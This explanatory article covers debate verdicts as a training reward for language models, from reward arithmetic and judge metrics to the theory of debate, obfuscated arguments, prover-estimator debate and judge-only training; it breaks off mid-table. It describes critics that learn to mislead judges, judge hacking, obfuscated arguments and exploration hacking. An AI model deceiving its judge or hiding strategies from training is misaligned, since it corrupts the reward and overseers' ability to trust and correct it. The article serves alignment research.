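# Debate verdicts as a training reward for language models

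## How a debate verdict becomes a reward

Debate training fine-tunes a language model on tasks where its answers are hard to check. Two copies of the model argue over an answer, a judge (usually a weaker model, sometimes a person) decides who won, and that decision becomes the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the scheme in 2018. Most of the experiments that followed did not update the models' weights and tested only whether a debate helps a judge. The reinforcement-learning runs that test the scheme on capable models writing their own answers date from 2026.

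Training on most useful work requires a judge because there is no answer key. A program can compare a mathematical result with a reference solution or run code against tests, but it cannot tell whether the code is maintainable, an example from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about research at Google DeepMind. People could tell, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, and training needs a great many attempts. So developers use a second language model to provide the reward. That model makes mistakes, and a procedure that rewards whatever persuades it will reward exploiting a mistake as readily as answering correctly, a failure known as judge hacking. The value of debate training depends on whether a model trained to win in front of such a judge becomes more accurate or only more convincing.

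### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In most designs, the same policy plays both the proposer, which gives an answer, and the critic, which comments on or attacks that answer, with a different prompt for each role. Some protocols add a rebuttal, in which the proposer replies. The judge is usually frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training.

In the paper behind the DeepMind post of the same title, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. One step of their simplest debate works as follows.

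1. The training program draws a question.
2. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
3. The critic, which sees the question and the visible solution, also reasons in private and then writes a short critique.
4. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and names a winner: the proposer if the final answer is correct, the critic if it is wrong. The program runs the judge eight times on the same text.
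5. The proposer receives the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*.
6. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, so that responses that earned more become more likely.

If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25, whether or not the answer is correct. These vote-based rewards always add up to one, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. Separate deductions apply to critiques that exceed the word limit and to badly formatted output.

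Repeated voting reduces noise in the reward. If the judge would accept a text three times out of four, a single vote gives a reward of either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43 around the mean of 0.75. The average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because if the judge tends to miss a certain kind of error, that tendency affects all eight votes.

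A graded verdict can also come from the judge model's probabilities instead of votes. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate without updating any weights, takes the probability that the judge assigns to each possible verdict in a single pass. This continuous score separates many answers that would tie with only a handful of votes. However, the judge cannot reason at length before it decides.

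### From vote share to update

A reward of 0.75 is hard to interpret on its own because it may be the best the policy can do on a hard question but a poor result on an easy one. A common solution is to have the policy answer the same question several times and compare each attempt's reward with the others'. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so the arithmetic below uses GRPO, which is widely published, and may differ from theirs in detail.

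In its plainest form, the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the mean reward of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \mu$$

Suppose four attempts at one question earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. The update makes the text of the first attempt more probable and the text of the last less probable, and the two middle attempts contribute nothing. On an easier question, the four attempts might earn 1, 0.875, 0.875 and 0.75. The mean is then 0.875, and the attempt with 0.75 has an advantage of −0.125. The update therefore makes an attempt that won six votes out of eight more probable in the first group but less probable in the second.

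GRPO as first published also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the two examples, this makes the largest advantage about 1.41 in both groups, although the gap from the mean is two votes in one group and one vote in the other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, calls this a difficulty bias, because rewards for very easy and very hard questions vary little, and dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division. The problem is especially relevant when the reward is a vote share, since chance alone produces gaps of about one vote in eight.

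Subtracting the mean also determines which of the judge's errors matter. If the judge is equally lenient with every attempt, for example by giving each one vote too many, the mean rises by the same amount as each reward and no advantage changes. A judge that accepts everything gives every attempt a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which uses the same family of algorithms on optimisation problems, discards groups with identical rewards because they carry no learning signal.

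The damage comes from judging errors that favour some attempts at a question over others. If three of four wrong answers earn 0.25 and the fourth, written in a more confident tone, earns 0.5, the mean is 0.3125 and the confident answer has an advantage of about +0.19. The update then makes that tone more likely, even though no attempt was correct. If the judge has the same weakness on other questions, their updates reinforce the tone too, and a small judging error can become a strong habit in the policy.

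Rewards are comparable only between responses to the same situation, so a debate of several turns needs an extra step. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random and generate the turns before it once. At the chosen turn, the policy writes several alternative responses, and the program continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update. When that turn belongs to the critic, the alternatives are several critiques of one solution. The critique that loses the proposer the most votes gets the highest reward, and that reward is the same whether the solution was right or wrong.

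### Learning from pairs of speeches

Verdicts can also guide training without being used directly as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of texts written for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses DPO because it is easier to implement and tune than standard reinforcement learning.

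The experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend, and each debater speaks twice. Each time the debater being trained has a turn, the program samples two speeches for that debater and continues the debate separately from each. Two turns produce four endings, and at each one the judge gives its confidence in the trained debater's answer. A speech's value is the average confidence over the endings that follow from it. If one opening speech leads to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 and the other to 0.5 and 0.3, their values are 0.7 and 0.4, and the first becomes the preferred speech.

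Standard DPO then maximises the average, over all pairs, of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_{\text{preferred}}-\log \rho_{\text{rejected}}]\big)$$

Here ρ is the probability that the policy now gives to a speech, given the debate so far, divided by the probability that the model gave it before this training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the policy shifts probability from the rejected speech to the preferred one. The constant β controls how far the policy may drift from its starting point.

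This formula ignores the margin of victory. Arnesen and colleagues therefore replaced the hard label with a target probability, σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)), where *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the values of the two speeches and γ is 7 for debate. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the target probability of preferring the better speech is about 0.89. If they are 0.70 and 0.68, it is about 0.53, close to indifference. Both routes compare alternatives in the same position, and the judge's opinion is the only source of the difference between them.

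### Measuring, labelling, rewarding

Papers on debate use verdicts in different ways, and a good result in one use does not carry over to another. Many experiments use verdicts to test a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after they read a debate, but did not train the debaters on the verdicts. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve under consultancy, a baseline in which one model argues to the judge unopposed (in this study, for an assigned answer). Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 went from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

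A verdict can also label an answer as correct or incorrect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's code and logic solutions more accurately after reading a critic's response. Such labels could serve as rewards, but the experiment did not include any training.

Rewarding a policy with debate verdicts changes the answers the judge sees. Late in training, those answers come from a model that thousands of earlier verdicts have shaped, so the judge's accuracy on the first batch is weak evidence of its accuracy on the last. Arcadia Alignment notes that most public experiments have used debate as an aid to evaluation, with little work on debate as a training reward.

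### What counts as success

At deployment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response. The critique and any rebuttal are there to make the reward more accurate. They consider the system to be working correctly even if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers end up right, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as hard as possible.

The main result of a training run is therefore proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct by a check the judge never sees. It can rise even when the judge's own accuracy falls. A critic that persuades the judge to reject correct answers makes the verdicts worse, but the policy may still improve if, among its attempts at a question, the correct ones lose fewer votes than the wrong ones. When the experimenters assign the answers, as Arnesen and colleagues did, proposer accuracy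 is meaningless, so the judge's accuracy has to be used instead.

Researchers need the right answers to compute proposer accuracy, so they work on mathematics, code and puzzles, where debate is least necessary. They withhold the answers from the judge and the reward, and use them only to measure the results. Arcadia Alignment defends this choice as a minimum test, arguing that if debate training brings no improvement on such tasks, it will almost certainly bring none on vaguer ones. But an improvement on these tasks would not show that debate training also works on vaguer ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk where no objective answer exists. Their check also covers only the final answer, so a correct result reached by bad reasoning counts as a success.

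Two comparison lines put an accuracy figure in context. In judge-only training, the same frozen judge scores the proposer's answer with no critic present; the literature calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Training on a verifiable reward (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with the known solution and pays 1 or 0. It serves as an approximate upper limit. Performance gap recovered expresses how far debate climbs from one line to the other:

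$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{debate}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{judge-only}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{verifiable}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{judge-only}}}$$

If judge-only training reaches 70% accuracy, debate 73% and the verifiable reward 80%, debate has recovered 30% of the gap between the other two. The raw accuracies should be reported with this ratio, because scores of 70%, 71% and 72% would give 50% for a gain of only one point. Kenton and colleagues calculate the ratio from each method's peak accuracy, which nobody can identify without the correct answers. In real use, a method that peaks high and then declines would be less useful than its score suggests.

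### Measuring the judge

When the judge accepts an answer, the verdict is a true positive if the answer is correct and a false positive if it is wrong. When the judge rejects an answer, the verdict is a true negative if the answer is wrong and a false negative if it is correct. For example, a judge might evaluate 100 answers, 65 of them correct, and produce 60 true positives, 20 false positives, 15 true negatives and 5 false negatives. The table compares this judge with one that accepts every answer.

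| Measure | Example judge | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of right verdicts) | 75% | 65% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Correct answers rejected | 5 of 65 | 0 of 65 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.42 | undefined (0/0) |

The two judges have fairly similar accuracy, although the second accepts every answer and so cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge's accuracy can also improve without any change in the judge. If training raises the share of correct answers from 65% to 80%, the accuracy of the judge that accepts everything also rises from 65% to 80%.

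Macro-F1 guards against this by computing an F1 score for correct answers and another for wrong answers, then taking their plain average. For correct answers, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which gives 120/145, or 0.83. For wrong answers, true negatives replace true positives, which gives 30/55, or 0.55. Elasky and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because accuracy would favour a judge that defaults to one verdict, and because judges in a consultancy tend to agree with the proposer.

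The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four counts:

$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}}\, N_{\text{rejected}}\, N_{\text{correct}}\, N_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The four factors under the square root are the numbers of answers the judge accepts, answers it rejects, correct answers, and wrong answers. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. In the example, the numerator is 60 × 15 − 20 × 5 = 800 and the denominator is the square root of 80 × 20 × 65 × 35, about 1,908, which gives 0.42. Kenton and colleagues treat a decline in this coefficient during training as their sign of reward hacking. The coefficient reflects deception by either side, because a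 proposer that fools the judge adds false positives and a critic that fools it adds false negatives.

When rewards are relative to a group, a false negative does more than withhold a reward. If four attempts are all correct and the judge accepts three and rejects one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the rejected answer has an advantage of −0.75. The update then pushes the policy away from a correct solution and towards whatever led the judge to accept the other three. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives the worse error for training because they teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, but their view that false negatives only withhold a reward is too mild for this case.

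## Why winning a debate should require honesty, and a test of the revised theory

Training on verdicts makes a policy more accurate only if being right is the best way to win. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that a capable opponent can make this true. In their game, two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Neither agent has to defend an assigned side, and both may give the same answer.

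### The original argument

The game has to be zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses. An agent that notices its opponent make a false statement then always gains by exposing it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both act honestly, but nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it. Two agents sharing a bonus could settle on false statements that sound consistent.

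Refuting a lie also has to be easier than sustaining one, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. A liar must keep every later statement consistent with the invented fact, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They tried this with human debaters who argued over whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge. If the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they ran no formal experiment.

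The judge must be able to settle the claim on which the debate ends. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge has to decide only its last step and doesn't need to weigh every beach, price and season. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

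Finally, training has to produce agents that debate well. Irving and colleagues were hopeful because self-play had worked in Go and chess, but they knew of no theory that guarantees good play. They described a cycle that could prevent it. Both agents learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

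If all of this holds, each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. An agent in the original 2018 game could agree with the other agent, but the critic in Kenton and colleagues' proposer–critic design earns votes only when the judge rejects the answer. A critic facing a correct answer therefore has a reason to mislead the judge, and in a later experiment with a small judge it learned to do so.

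### What a weak judge can settle in principle

Irving and colleagues supported the idea of a weak judge and strong debaters with a result from complexity theory, the study of the resources needed to solve problems. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the two can answer the questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Judge-only training resembles this second case.

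An opponent extends the judge's reach. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she has a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y* from Bob:

$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here *H* is the judge's decision on question *q*, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

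Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers four for 1–8 and three for 9–16. Bob knows the second half contains only two, so he challenges that count. Alice splits that half again, claiming one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob challenges 13–16. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 rounds, even though nobody could check that many numbers one by one.

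The judge in this example does very little, but Bob must know in every round which half contains the false count. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't matter how Bob knows. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a small image classifier to recognise a digit from either four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it and used it as the judge. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them.

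| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, lie can change | Honest player wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain depends on making the liar name a digit before play begins. With four pixels, this rule alone adds about 25 percentage points. Without it, the liar may switch to whichever wrong digit fits the revealed pixels. The test was demanding in that the experimenters tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

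Both players chose their moves by tree search rather than with a trained model, simulating 10,000 continuations per move and scoring them with the judge itself. This tested whether honesty wins when both sides play close to their best, but did not test whether training would lead a model to play that way. The experiment also had no consultancy baseline, in which one player reveals all the pixels, so it cannot separate the benefit of an opponent from the benefit of well-chosen pixels.

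When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread across many pairs of digits, but in debates the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rule against revealing black pixels caused this, since an honest player could otherwise disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have white. Honesty won most games, but the search found the judge's weakest points, and the remaining losses were concentrated there.

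### Which errors, and whose effort

The argument holds up better when the judge's mistakes are random than when they are systematic. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues think there is some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' own ability limits debate, but whether people reach that level is an open empirical question. They suggest using the majority vote of several judges, which helps only if the judges don't share the bias.

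The argument also assumes that both debaters are about equally strong and that both try to win. If Alice is much stronger, she can tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using the same weights for both sides equalises their ability but doesn't ensure that both try to win. If a critic withholds a good objection, a false answer goes unrefuted, and the update then reinforces it. The verdict can also distort effort when only winning or losing counts, because a debater who is behind gains by taking risks, which may include making misleading statements.

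Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* whether the central claim holds outside domains where statements are easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception. The digits experiment does not address either question, because its evidence is pixels that nobody can fake.

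### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates, many about physics problems, in which people played all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false.

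Their simplest illustration concerns prime numbers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with many steps. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater offers a proof anyway, dividing the candidate factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and stating for each range that it contains no factor. Nine of the statements are true and one is false. To say which one is false, the honest debater would have to narrow down the factors, a task so hard that common forms of encryption depend on it.

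Each time the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten more. After five rounds, the honest debater has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having picked the range with the flaw every time. In almost every debate, the judge therefore checks a true statement and rules for the dishonest debater.

Siding with the doubter would not solve the problem, because a dishonest debater can claim that a long, correct proof has a wrong step without saying which. To the judge, this looks nearly the same as an honest debater doubting a flawed argument, since in both cases one side gives a complicated argument and the other objects without locating an error. The judge must therefore either reward obfuscation by trusting such arguments or penalise long but correct reasoning by distrusting them.

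Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart, and they describe how to construct such arguments. The debater argues for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats the process. Eventually a liar can derive the answer from assumptions that include several false ones, without knowing which are false. Honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a final step to side with the honest debater.

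This problem makes the PSPACE result much less promising. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for problems in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are the problems for which a debater can write out a complete proof that a checker using random choices can verify.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) worked within a limit of this kind. Their protocols let an honest debater win using little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

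### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the short debates of the original scheme without rewarding obfuscation. In their protocol, a prover takes the proposer's role and an estimator replaces the critic. The estimator only has to assign each claim a probability of being true, rather than find a flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes, and the prover receives a small reward that is higher, on average, the more this probability favours its answer.
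2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims that together decide it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier number. The prover gains the difference if it predicted the direction of the error and loses it if it predicted the opposite. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
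5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom, a human judgement settles the last small claim, and the program compares the estimator's probability with that judgement.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and its later numbers for the subclaims imply only 0.6. A prover that called 0.9 too high gains 0.3 times the stake for that round, on average.

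In the prime example, the estimator can state that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each claim that a particular range contains no factor then has a probability of 0.9, while the probability that all ten claims are true is 0, which agrees with the estimator's initial view that the number is not prime. If the prover picks a range and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because it would have to know where the flaw is to gain from the estimator's uncertainty.

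A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a correct proof. If ten steps are all true and all necessary, it can claim that exactly one is false. Each probability is then off by only 0.1, but the implied probability of the conclusion falls from 1 to 0. To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ times ε:

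$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The ten-step proof has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such arguments with the claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a dishonest estimator loses more when the debate exposes it than it gained earlier.

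The main theorem links the prover's reward to its accuracy. Over *d* rounds of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument, which can also answer all of its own subclaims, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. For every prover strategy, honest or not, there is also an estimator that enforces

$$\text{average reward}\le\frac{\Pr[\text{answer correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

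where η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Against such an estimator, a prover that is often wrong cannot earn as much as an honest one. This is the property that a training reward needs, and in principle developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked.

The differences in reward are small, however. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, which is about 1,000 here. Ordinary recursive debate, with one of ten subclaims challenged at random, would need about 100,000 debates.

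The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, not that a model can learn to be one. It builds the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run. Their bound on the estimator's size grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so each round must split an argument into only a few subclaims. They recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against an opponent that has adapted to it.

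The protocol protects against obfuscation by rejecting some correct arguments. If every argument the prover can find is unstable, the prover loses even when both players know that the answer is right. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling them with machine-checked proofs instead. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments were also long chains in which one error could undo the conclusion, so the protocol may reject many of the cases that raised the problem. In a July 2026 revision, three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

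### What a safety case asks of the reward

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their example is an AI company's internal research agent, which might sabotage its work, for instance by producing false results.

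Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a computation too large for anyone to run, which would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge to settle the end of every line of argument. They assume that this full expansion would give correct answers in the chosen domain, and they want debate to reach the same answers with a small fraction of the computation. The reward can then be wrong in two ways. Debate may fail to match the full expansion, as happens with obfuscated arguments, or the judges' errors may make the full expansion itself wrong.

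Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to cancel out over training, so they ask for a limit on systematic error. When a model stands in for human judges, the limit has to cover two sources of error, because people may be biased about the question and the model may wrongly predict what they would decide. Trial debates on problems with known answers could provide evidence of how large the systematic error is, but the results might not carry over to other problems, and it is unclear how low the error has to be.

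They also need evidence that the debaters are trying to win. A model could avoid certain strategies during training so that the reward never reinforces them, a behaviour known as exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to hold the prover fixed and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward falls a long way, the estimator could have been playing better than it was.

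More thorough exploration helps only if the reward is sound, because with a faulty reward it may uncover more ways to exploit the judge. Even if everything works, the argument would show only that errors are rare, so the sketch applies only to settings where a few bad actions can do little damage and training continues during use. Buhl and colleagues don't believe anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis.

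### A first attempt to train the players

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, implemented prover–estimator debate with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Two much larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, settled the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

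The estimator trained on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, and an estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration, using labels derived from the larger models' decisions. They updated the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

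Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, was almost flat, so the prover barely changed during training. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters were similarly noisy. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

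Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is structural, not a matter of scale. In their view, a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if gradient-based training never finds that equilibrium. This is true in general, and both the 2018 paper and the safety-case sketch list convergence as an open problem. But the experiment offers little evidence that it explains this failure. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations, which allows about 20 updates to the prover. The prover barely changed, so its failure cannot show what behavior the game's incentives would produce. The abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover whose policy hardly changed and whose reward was mostly negative.

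The set-up also did not meet the theorem's conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise a good result only if the prover can answer its own subclaims and support its answer with a stable argument. Small models that struggle to split a claim about a long passage into relevant parts satisfy neither condition. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and the lack of any direct measure of obfuscation as limitations, and write that larger experiments might provide a better test. They do not report final accuracy on QuALITY or results for the ordinary debate they had planned as a comparison, so it is unclear from the run whether the prover became more accurate or only more convincing.

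To separate the possible causes, they suggest that further work start with claims a program can check, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the two players adapt to each other. If the prover's policy then changed a lot and its reward rose while its answers got no better, the case for a structural mismatch would be much stronger. Kenton and colleagues, who trained a far more capable model with a simpler form of debate, did see behaviour that resembles an equilibrium.

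## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's verdicts with no opponent

Judge-only training is the baseline that debate has to beat. It also shows the effect of a judge's errors most clearly, because only the answer can influence the verdict. Some errors only slow training down, while others make it favor false answers over true ones.

### Random errors and systematic errors

If a judge would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, but each verdict is flipped at random with probability *e*, a right answer earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong one earns *e*. The gap between them is 1 − 2*e*, so flipping one verdict in five reduces it from 1 to 0.6. An imperfect judge that accepted an answer with probability *p* before the flips accepts it with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p* after them, so every difference in average reward between two answers is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.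 As long as *e* is below one half, no difference changes sign, and the policy still learns what it would have learned from the unflipped verdicts, though it needs more samples.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works this out for a policy that can give only good or bad answers and trains with GRPO. If *x* is the share of bad answers, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\eta J\,x^2(1-x)^2}{\sigma}$$

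Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. *J* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts (TPR) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (FPR). If a perfect judge's verdicts are each flipped at random with probability *e*, *J* is 1 − 2*e*. The share of wrong answers the model gives falls to zero if *J* is positive and rises to one if *J* is negative. If *J* is zero, the policy drifts. The size of *J* affects only the speed of the change.

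*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction on programming tasks, using test suites that passed some faulty programs but still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones on average. As the theory predicts for a positive *J*, training did not amplify the faulty programs. But an average over all tasks hid the fact that close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs, which were concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

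A judge's systematic errors depend on what the answer looks like. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language-model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. If a judge accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than it accepts right answers, that kind earns the highest reward available. A theory that puts all wrong answers in a single class cannot represent this, because it treats the false positive rate (FPR) as a fixed property of the judge. The FPR is an average over the wrong answers the policy gives, so it can change as training changes those answers.

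### A worked example

Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence. The policy that does best under this rule has a simple form:

$$\text{new weight}\;\propto\;\text{old weight}\times e^{\,r/\beta}$$

The factor on the right scales the old policy's probability for each answer according to the reward *r*. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

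Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answers. Half are right, and the judge accepts 80% of them. Another 48% are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 10% of them. The remaining 2% are wrong but persuasive, and the judge accepts 98% of them. At the start of training, the judge gives the correct verdict on about 83% of all answers.

| β | Right answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts | Correct verdicts |
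|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 47% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 9% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 19% | 83% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 41% | 59% | 91% | 34% |
| 0.02 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 98% | 2% |

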